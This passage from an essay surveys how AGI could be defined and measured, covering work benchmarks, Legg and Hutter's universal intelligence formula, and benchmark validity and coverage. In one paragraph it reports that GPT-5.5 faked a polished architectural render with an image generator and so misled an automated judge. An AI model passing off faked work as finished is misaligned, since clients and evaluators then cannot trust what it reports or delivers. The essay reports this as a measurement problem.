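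Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran GDPval tasks on newer models in September and found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Its version of the benchmark compares models with one another, not with professionals, so it doesn't measure how far either model has passed the human standard.

GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, confidential personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Its prompts also supply the full context, which workers often have to find for themselves. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This matters for the Charter criterion, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

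### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from work that clients had bought. They found O\*NET less suited to freelance work and used the categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They excluded projects that required physical labour, teamwork or interaction with the client, projects whose results take time to appear, and projects that evaluators could not easily judge in a web browser. They recruited 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each, and added some projects from elsewhere.

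An AI agent receives the client's brief and any input files, and must deliver the whole project. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides. The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects it completes to this standard.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
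|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Coverage | 44 occupations | 23 of Upwork's 64 categories |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in 2025 paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, at a medium effort setting, according to the project's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Effort settings probably don't explain most of that gap. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, video and 3D modelling, at which models were much weaker than at office documents. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the original setup held models back, since it had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the relevant software. Still, both lists consist of paid digital work, so whether GPT-5.2 does "most" of such work depends on which list is used.

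The first results also show that weighting projects by their dollar value can change a ranking. Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but the projects GPT-5 completed were worth more in total ($1,180, compared with $858 for Grok 4). The leading agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the available money.

Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1% for Fable 5. Some of the rise may come from a better harness, which gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more professional software and a second agent that criticised their drafts.

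The evaluators are still human because an automated judge accepted too many projects. The Center for AI Safety calibrated the judge on older models, but the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators accepted. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished view of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the actual 3D model to see that it was crude.

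The leaderboard has no score for GPT-6 Astra, but Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 professional tasks in 55 sub-industries, reports a pass rate of 42.6% for it. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the tasks but has an overall score of 77.4%, presumably because the score includes credit for partly finished work. Whether Gemini 4 Carbon can do "most" of these tasks therefore depends on whether partial success counts.

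### One task can hold up the rest

A job includes work that isn't on its task list, such as noticing what needs doing, finding out what the client meant and deciding whether the result is good enough. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores on these benchmarks to change jobs more than eliminate them, with workers spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

Patwardhan and colleagues' own figures show how much checking can matter. A professional takes 404 minutes on average to complete one of the public tasks, and GPT-5 is about 90 times faster. But an expert then needs 109 minutes to review the product, and GPT-5's work beats the professional's only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task in all other cases, the expected time is

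4 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

which makes the whole process only 1.12 times faster than the professional working alone. Even an instantaneous model that never failed would make it only 3.7 times faster as long as the review still took 109 minutes. Skipping the review would be risky. When experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing products, they judged about 3% to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong if someone had used them.

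The same reasoning applies to any job. If a machine instantly does the work that used to take 90% of the hours, but a person must still do the rest, the job goes at most ten times faster.

"Most economically valuable work" could describe two very different systems. Given ten equally large occupations, one system might do all the work in nine and none in the tenth, while another might do 90% of the work in each. Both do 90% of the total work, but the first has automated nine occupations and the second none. Nilsson's test counts whole jobs, so it would score the two systems differently.

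### New work and falling prices

A catalogue of paid work also goes out of date. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and colleagues compared the US Census Bureau's lists of job titles over several decades and estimated that about 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. A new title isn't always a new task, since some titles name a narrower specialty. But a list fixed in 1940 would have left out servicing wind turbines and writing software.

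In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation displaces people from some tasks, while new tasks in which people have an advantage bring them back into work. Something similar may be happening with AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that clients are combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects have larger budgets.

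Mazeika and colleagues reply that AI may differ from earlier machines. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they moved to next. An AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have general cognitive skills, they argue, and could take on new jobs as they appeared. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the absence of overfitting. A system built to do the jobs on the current list might meet the criterion today and fail it when the list changed. To rule that out, an evaluator would need evidence about how the system handles unfamiliar work, which a list of existing jobs doesn't provide.

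Measuring work by its market value also makes the result depend on prices. Suppose an economy spends $60 billion on bookkeeping and $40 billion on care, and a system learns to do all the bookkeeping. By value, it can do 60% of the work. Competition then cuts the price of bookkeeping by 99%, while people buy the same amount of it as before. Bookkeeping is now worth $0.6 billion, so the system can do only 1.5% of the work by value, although it has lost no ability. A system could therefore meet the Charter criterion and later stop meeting it because its success lowered the price of the work it does.

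One remedy for falling prices is to fix the list of work and its prices at some date, much as statisticians track the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Mazeika and colleagues do this with a measure they call "autoflation". For a fixed set of projects, they find the cheapest acceptable way of completing each one, by human or AI, and calculate how far the total cost has fallen below what the freelancers originally charged. But a fixed basket can't include new work, so this remedy makes the problem of outdated lists worse. Updating the basket every few years would help with both problems, although a system's status could then change with each update.

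### Abilities that nobody pays for

GDP includes a meal cooked in a restaurant but not the same meal cooked at home, or the hours people spend raising their own children, caring for a sick parent or running a local club. Leaving out unpaid work makes some sense for forecasting effects on employment, but less for defining general intelligence, because settling a quarrel between children takes the same general ability whether or not anyone is paid to do it.

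A list of paid work also leaves out some harmful abilities. No official catalogue lists extortion or planning a terrorist attack as an occupation, and a system could become far more capable of either without raising its score on any list of legitimate work. A list of paid jobs would include some of the skills an attacker needs, because governments pay soldiers and intelligence analysts, and companies hire penetration testers to break into their own networks. But weighting the list by wages would give these skills little importance compared with retail management, and someone worried about security would give them much more.

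### Every task or every occupation?

A 2023 survey suggests that AI researchers don't treat "all tasks" and "all occupations" as the same milestone. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them when machines would reach human-level ability, using different versions of the question. In one version, they asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, they asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, again by machines that were better and cheaper. The median date for all tasks was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027, as Aguilera Briones notes. The median date for all occupations was 2116.

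These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is either a collection of tasks or one large task, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation too. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the gap is unlikely to mean that one group was more optimistic. Both questions asked what would be feasible, not when employers would adopt the machines.

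Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the gap but thought it might be an effect of framing. "Every task" may make respondents think of short, well-defined problems like those in benchmarks, while "occupation" may make them think of a whole working life, including clients, emergencies and unwritten duties. The occupation question also came after questions about particular jobs, including one that respondents expected to be among the last to be automated, and having just pictured a difficult case may have led them to give a later date. If framing explains the gap, respondents may have overlooked hard tasks when they gave the earlier date and focused too much on them when they gave the later one.

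Dates from surveys with different wording are therefore hard to compare. Suppose a new survey asked when AI would outperform leading professionals in every non-physical occupation, and told respondents to assume that this would happen before 2100. Its median date might be decades earlier than 2116 even if nobody had changed their mind. The assumption would rule out later dates, and the question would leave out physical jobs such as plumbing, which might be among the last to be automated.

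To isolate the effect of the wording, a survey would have to split one panel at random and ask one half about "tasks" and the other about "occupations". It would have to use the same exclusions and the same standard for both halves, and not ask either half about particular jobs first.

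## Can a definition average over every possible environment?

A list of paid work leaves out unpaid abilities and jobs that don't exist yet. A definition that covered every possible task would include both, and nobody would need to list the tasks if a formula could set each one's weight.

Shane Legg, who helped coin the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed such a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed existing definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one, which describes intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed it mathematically.

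### The formula

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment produces an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round and a player guesses how many heads will come up, winning the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this framework, so an environment is a task in the sense used so far.

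The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set *E*. The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
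- *E* contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

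*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) informally describes this measure of intelligence as the sum of an agent's performance in all computable environments, with simpler ones counting more.

The cap on total reward means the definition does not need a separate rule for weighing early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. Under the cap, rewards must eventually dwindle, so the rewards in each environment already determine how much early and late success count.

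The formula specifies two of the six parts of a task-based definition, the task space and the weights. It has no comparator, pass mark or required share because it only produces a score. Legg and Hutter deliberately set no limit on computing power, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. Defining AGI with this formula would still require a cut-off, such as a typical person's score, which nobody knows.

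### Why simple environments count more

*E* contains infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. If the total is finite, only finitely many environments can have a weight above any given level, and extremely complex ones must have very little. But requiring a finite total doesn't explain why the weight should halve with each added bit of complexity.

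For that, Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward expecting simple patterns.

Sometimes this expectation leads to disaster. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to $10 notes one at a time and hands each one over if the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note, "yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, but on that round the questioner shoots anyone who gives it. A dim player who missed the pattern might survive by luck. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards good judgement on average, even if that judgement sometimes fails.

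The weights also penalise narrow systems. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would do very well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that records which actions have led to reward after which observations, then usually repeats the most successful action but tries a random one 10% of the time. This learner would score higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments.

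However, the same weights make most human work almost irrelevant to the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. The exact cutoff depends on technical choices, but there must be one because the weights have a finite total. A program that simulated a tax adviser's clients, with their language and the tax code, might be millions of bits long, so an agent could become an excellent tax adviser without visibly raising its score.

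Complexity isn't the same as difficulty either, as Legg and Hutter point out. An elaborate environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. Complexity also isn't the same as importance. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection seems right if the aim is to define AGI. Occam's razor is advice about which hypothesis to believe. It doesn't imply that running a hospital should count for less than noughts and crosses because it takes longer to describe.

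### Why nobody can compute the score

To calculate *K*(μ), one would have to find a program that describes μ and prove that no shorter one does. This can't be done in general, because some of the shorter programs may run for ever, and no algorithm can identify every program that does. A search can find a short program that describes μ, but its length is only an upper limit on *K*(μ). The sum also has infinitely many terms.

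Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern that allows a shorter description, and statisticians can check for only some of the possible patterns. If "random" meant passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. The enumeration argument against defining AGI by a task suite relies on similar reasoning.

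In practice, they suggest testing agents on a sample of environments and replacing *K* with a computable measure that also accounts for running time. Legg and Joel Veness later pursued this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which describes the original measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already defined and that no computer can run. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that a table of stored responses could score almost as well. It uses a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less, so copying AIXI's early moves is enough to get nearly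 the same score. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result, because they do not care how an absurdly large table works if it does well across a huge range of environments. A table of answers to a thousand test questions is different, because it fails on any new question.

### Simple on which computer?

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. If a machine has the rules of chess built in, a program that sets up a chess game can be very short. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, a particular computer on which to measure length.

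Computer scientists often ignore the choice of machine because it changes complexity by a limited amount. A program for one machine will run on another once a translator is added, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the program. A 100-bit translator makes no practical difference to a description billions of bits long, but in Legg and Hutter's formula, 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

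In an extreme example, Leike and Hutter construct a measure that gives 99.9% of the weight to one environment, where the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward for ever, or to "hell", with no reward for ever. Any agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. By choosing which move leads to hell, they can make AIXI score close to zero. The ordinary environments share the remaining 0.1% of the weight, about what they would have if each of their programs were ten bits longer, so a change that is tiny by the standards of complexity theory is enough to overturn every score.

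A second construction uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but never rewards it again after it first departs from that policy. If the policy is to do nothing and the environment is given enough weight, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that this measure of intelligence, which Hutter helped devise, is entirely subjective.

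Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a "natural" machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find one by considering how easily machines simulate each other, but his method did not produce a stable set of weights. If we instead required a short translator to or from a standard machine, we would still have to choose the standard machine. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. That may be true of ordinary programming languages, but no theorem guarantees it. Choosing the reference machine therefore has the same effect as choosing weights for a list, although the chosen weights are harder to see.

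### The No Free Lunch theorems

Equal weights don't help, although they seem to favour no one. The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997, show why. In the version Majumdar uses, every learning algorithm has the same expected error, averaged uniformly over all possible problems.

Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and must predict the sixth. If every six-digit sequence of 0s and 1s is equally likely, the earlier digits don't help, and every prediction rule is right half the time. Now suppose the shortest program for 010101 is five bits shorter than the shortest one for 010100. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, 010101 counts 32 times as much, and a learner that continues the pattern is right 97% of the time.

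Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't weight environments uniformly, so they rejected the criticism that the theorems make universal intelligence impossible. They allowed that some broader theorem might limit every agent a computer could run, but they knew of none.

Majumdar concludes from the No Free Lunch theorems only that a claim about general learning must specify a distribution of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no system could be good at everything computable, because a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that each task needs separate effort, but one method of addition handles infinitely many sums. Their conclusion may be correct, since some computable tasks need more time or memory than any real system has, but the theorems don't establish it.

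### Is the average just another task?

The philosopher David Barack and the DeepMind researcher Andrew Jaegle doubt that any choice of weights can capture general intelligence. In *Extended Intelligence* (2022), they argue that a task suite, or an infinite set of tasks with weights, "in fact defines a specific task", which is to get the highest score on that particular evaluation. They apply this argument to Legg and Hutter by name.

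The mathematics supports Barack and Jaegle. One could draw an environment at random, using the weights as probabilities, and then let the agent act in it. Leike and Hutter treat this mixture as a single environment and define an agent's intelligence as its expected reward there. But a single task can require great versatility. The decathlon is one event, and winning it is good evidence of all-round athletic ability, even though its scoring rules could have been different. Barack and Jaegle's argument shows that no score measures generality independently of such rules, but it doesn't show that all scores are equally narrow.

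They also claim that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, not to the agent alone. They compare Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Stone Age, with George, who presses buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with much less effort, but the factory does most of the work. Fred would do badly on a modern aptitude test, as would George on a test of the skills Fred needed. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, reaches a similar view for a different reason. Whether software succeeds depends on the hardware that runs it and on its surroundings, including the people who judge the result, so Bennett thinks claims about the software alone are pointless.

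Barack and Jaegle infer that AGI in the strict sense is impossible. They consider the objection that engineers might build a system that beats the smartest human at every task people now do. They reply that such a system would exist only in a future context, with new technology and infrastructure, in which people's abilities would also have changed. This is a good reason not to compare a future machine with people today, but it doesn't rule out comparing machines and people at the same time and with the same tools, as Burnell and colleagues propose. Barack and Jaegle allow such comparisons as long as the evaluator specifies the tasks and the context, and they advise making both resemble the conditions in which people live and work.

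### How fragile is a pass mark?

Majumdar defines a system as an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computing power, memory, experience, time and tools. The definition has nine conditions, including that experience with some tasks must improve performance on others and that the system's confidence must match its success rate. The most important condition here is breadth, which requires the system to reach the pass mark on tasks that together carry at least a stated share of the distribution's weight.

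Whether a system counts as general depends on the distribution over tasks. If it passes one task and fails another, an evaluator can make it succeed by putting all the weight on the first or fail by putting all the weight on the second. Requiring success under every possible distribution would not help, because one of those distributions puts all the weight on the system's worst task, so the system would have to pass every task.

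Small changes in the weights can also change whether a system qualifies. Suppose a definition allows a system to fail tasks carrying up to 5% of the weight, and a system fails 4%. An evaluator then moves 2% of the total weight onto a task the system fails, taking it proportionally from the whole distribution. The original failures now account for 98% of 4%, or 3.92%, and the added 2% brings the total to 5.92%, so the system no longer qualifies.

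| Weight moved onto a failed task | Failure rate | Success rate | Within the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00% | 96.00% | yes |
| 1% | 4.96% | 95.04% | yes |
| 2% | 5.92% | 94.08% | no |
| 5% | 8.80% | 91.20% | no |

Majumdar refers to "arbitrarily small" changes in the abstract, but the theorem requires a change larger than the tolerance, which is 5% in this example. A smaller change is enough here only because the system starts close to the limit. If it had failed just 1% of the tasks by weight, the evaluator would have had to move more than 4% of the weight to disqualify it.

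The average is much more stable than the verdict. Moving 2% of the weight lowers the success rate by only 1.92 percentage points. More generally, if every task has a score between 0 and 1, moving a given share of the weight can't change the average by more than that share. The verdict is fragile because it depends on a pass mark, a problem that affects school exams as much as AGI. Evaluators can deal with much of this problem by publishing the average and the system's margin above the pass mark. A system can still have a high average while failing completely at something important, so they should report serious failures separately.

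### Can any procedure certify AGI?

Majumdar proves that no computer program can take an agent's description and decide correctly, for every possible agent, whether the agent meets the definition of AGI. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a computer science result from the 1950s. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

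This limit applies to a single procedure that must work for all programs. No algorithm can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop, but anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" will stop. Similarly, engineers might show that one particular system meets a definition of AGI even though their method would not work on every system.

The problem is easier still because Majumdar's agents must stay within fixed resources, whereas Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run without limit. If there are finitely many tasks and each has a time limit, an evaluator could in principle run the system on all of them. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but the problem would still be decidable.

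Majumdar also infers that a self-improving AI cannot safely rely on certifying its own generality. This is true if the AI needs a certifier that is infallible for every possible successor. But an AI choosing between two successors would need only good evidence about those two, much as a company can hire a competent accountant without a procedure for judging everyone in the world.

### Are humans general?

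Most definitions of AGI take human breadth as their standard, which would be odd if humans were not general. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that they are not. They distinguish two reasons for calling people general: an educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly, and people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They think both reasons are circular, because each relies on defining generality by what humans can do and then treating humans as the model of it. In their view, evolution made people good at learning what mattered for survival. Besides Magnus Carlsen's chess, they point to echolocation, which some animals do far better than people.

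In replying that a brain can learn anything computable, Hassabis and Musk treat the brain as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that never runs out of time or memory. A person with enough paper could work through a chess program's instructions by hand. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and at a minute per position, a person would take about 380 years to reproduce one second of its play. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore consider the theoretical point irrelevant.

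They add that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, meaning rules that turn inputs into outputs. A rough calculation supports this. A brain that stored 10^15 bits could be in at most 2^(10^15) different states. Yet there are more than 2^(10^18) different rules for giving a yes-or-no answer based on 60 yes-or-no facts, so the brain could represent almost none of them. But the same is true of any computer anyone could build, so by that standard nothing will ever be general. Nearly all of these rules also have no pattern, and nobody would want to learn them. Counting them all equally repeats the assumption behind the No Free Lunch theorems.

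Hassabis and LeCun also disagree about machines. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reported in 2026 that Hassabis believed AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun suggested that current language models are not intelligent. Neither claim follows from a view on whether human intelligence is general, since a machine could match people's breadth either way.

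Much of the dispute about whether humans are general is about how much weight each environment should get. If every possible function counts equally, humans have almost no generality. If simple environments count most, nobody knows how well people would do. Legg and Hutter suspect that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people, because much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information. People do much better on the tasks that fill human lives, partly because they have built their schools, jobs and games around what they can learn. A definition of AGI can reasonably use those tasks if its purpose is to compare machines with people, but a machine that meets it has shown human breadth, not competence at everything.

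## Can a sample of tasks stand in for all of them?

Even if a definition covers only the tasks people do in their lives, there are too many to test one by one. Pollsters can't question every voter, so they question a random sample. Similarly, an evaluator who could draw human tasks at random wouldn't need a complete list.

### What 300 random tasks would show

Imagine that an evaluator draws 300 tasks at random and a system passes every one. If the system's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be

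0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. A higher failure rate would make it less likely still. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about 1% of the time. As a rule of thumb, *n* passes without a failure put the failure rate below 3/*n*. If the system had failed three of the 300 tasks, the limit would be about 2.6%.

The size of the task space doesn't appear in this calculation, so a sample of 300 tasks is as informative about a trillion tasks as about a million. No one has to write down the weights either, as long as the probability of drawing each task equals its weight. Random sampling would provide the link between tested and untested tasks that the enumeration argument requires.

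The result applies only to tasks drawn from the same source by the same procedure. It also assumes that the 300 results are independent. If the tasks came from 30 templates with ten variants each, and the system always passed or failed a template's variants together, the evaluator would have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the system's failure rate would rise to 9.5%. A system with a low average failure rate can also fail every task of a rare kind. If emergencies make up 0.5% of the tasks, a system that mishandles every emergency still has a 22% chance of passing all 300.

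Small failure rates compound over long jobs. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 independent steps without error only about 37% of the time. To do so nine times out of ten, it could fail at only about one step in a thousand, and establishing that rate would take roughly 2,800 random steps without a failure. Real systems may do better because they can notice and repair their mistakes, which is a reason to test whole jobs as well as single steps.

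### No population to draw from

A pollster can draw a sample from an electoral roll, but there is no comparable list of human tasks. Before two evaluators could draw tasks at random, they would have to agree on how often translating a contract should come up compared with comforting a child. Catalogues of paid work come closest to such a list, but they have the gaps already described. Most test suites are instead convenience samples, made up of tasks that are easy to collect, fit into a text prompt and have answers a computer can mark.

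Making a sample larger doesn't correct for bias in how it was collected. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, received about 2.4 million replies to its presidential poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who then won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had taken many of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, and Landon's supporters were more likely to reply.

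Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made the best-known version of this complaint about AI in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. He walks through oddly chosen rooms until he reaches a door marked "everything else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues thought researchers were treating a few influential benchmarks like that museum. As Branford and Kraft explain in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which people take to represent a task or a set of abilities.

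Raji and colleagues' main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. Researchers treated progress on these as progress in vision and language understanding generally. But about 120 of the 1,000 categories in the standard ImageNet competition are dog breeds. Nobody would have chosen those categories by working out what vision requires. Raji and colleagues objected to the claim of generality, not to benchmarks for particular purposes, because every dataset is finite and comes from a particular context.

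That objection is sound, but an arbitrary collection can still be informative. A visitor might learn a lot about the outside world from a museum with well-chosen rooms. Whether a suite of tasks is informative depends on what psychologists call its validity.

### Content validity and construct validity

A teacher can estimate how many of the 20,000 words in a school dictionary a pupil can spell by testing the pupil on 100 of them chosen at random. If the pupil spells 70 correctly, the estimate is 70% of the dictionary. This is the standard psychometric approach to sampling, and it requires the tester to first define the domain, which here is the dictionary.

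A test has content validity if its items cover everything it is supposed to measure. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives the example of a benchmark for "agentic tool use", which might sample the full range of ways to use software tools or only those that are easy to score automatically. A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside standard, such as later performance at work.

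Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. Branford and Kraft quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that the question of construct validity arises whenever testers interpret a score as a measure of something "not 'operationally defined'". The spelling test needs only content validity as long as the teacher makes claims only about spelling the words in the dictionary. If the teacher reports the score as "verbal ability", someone has to show that spelling reflects verbal ability.

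Task-based definitions of AGI are partly an attempt to avoid having to show that tasks measure a hidden quality called intelligence. If AGI simply *is* success across a task space, an evaluator only has to show that the test suite covers that space. The enumeration problem makes even this hard, because nobody has clearly defined the space.

Benchmark authors often don't try to show that their tasks represent the ability they want to measure. Branford and Kraft cite a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured, or none, and slightly less than half gave no argument or evidence that they measured it. Caban cites a study that also found flaws in individual tasks, in seven out of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, presumably because the correct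 outcome was often to leave the bookings unchanged. Choosing tasks at random can't correct such errors, because the chosen tasks would still be badly scored.

### How much do existing tests cover?

With a list of abilities, researchers can at least count how many test questions bear on each one. The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act names 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies relevant to severe risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions under these headings in *Bench-2-CoP*.

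They first had experts label a sample of 597 questions, then compared three language models with the experts and used the one that agreed with them best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the rest. Averaged across benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. These shares overlap, because one question can fall under several headings. Many capabilities had very few questions:

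| Capability | Questions |
|---|---|
| Processing several media, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning and strategy | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 31 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Even the first figure is too high, because most of those questions come from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and only describe a picture or diagram in words.

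Other writers have overstated this result. Caban, for example, repeats it as a finding about all public benchmarks, but Prandi and colleagues examined only six and deliberately left out coding and mathematics tests, some of which would have been relevant to automated AI research. Their question total is also misleadingly large. It includes 115,700 questions from MMLU, but about 100,000 of those appear to be training questions that MMLU's creators gathered from other datasets. The test itself has about 14,000.

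The small counts are uncertain too. Gemini found 76% of the capability labels the experts had assigned, and about a fifth of the labels it assigned were wrong. A sample of 597 would contain few or no examples of the rarest capabilities, so it is weak evidence of how well Gemini recognised them. The broad pattern is still believable, because a multiple-choice exam is unlikely to test whether a system evades oversight. Adding 100,000 more questions of the same kind would not change the zeros in the table.

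In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) measured coverage within a much narrower domain. They studied τ²-Bench, in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The agent uses software tools, such as one that finds a reservation or one that cancels it. Each task has a correct sequence of tools, so researchers can compare tasks by sequence rather than wording. Ten tools would allow 10 million seven-step sequences, though many would make no sense, such as changing a reservation after cancelling it.

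Benchmark authors usually write a story first and then work out which tools it requires, which tends to produce the same few patterns. Keren and colleagues started with the tools instead. They trained a simple statistical model to propose sequences of tools, and a language model judged whether each sequence was plausible. For the airline, 86.7% of the statistical model's proposals were plausible, compared with 6.7% when tools were picked at random. They then grouped 2,000 candidates by similarity, took a central example from each group and wrote a task around it.

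The new benchmark has the same number of tasks as the old one but much more variety. The average difference between two tool sequences, measured by how many tools must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, rose by up to 124%. The proportion of distinct tool combinations rose by up to 111%. Asking a language model directly for varied sequences worked less well. Of 100 airline sequences that GPT-6 Luna wrote, 56 were distinct, compared with 68 from the new method.

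Scores fell sharply on the new tasks. With one simulated customer, Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 72% to 34% on the airline tasks and from 88% to 44% on the shop tasks. But Keren and colleagues also made the new tasks harder on purpose, by making customers vaguer and less cooperative and adding decoys such as a suitable flight with no free seats. In a separate comparison on the same two domains, these changes alone cut success rates by 36% to 55%, enough to explain the whole drop. The lower scores therefore don't show that the old benchmark missed failures because of poor coverage.

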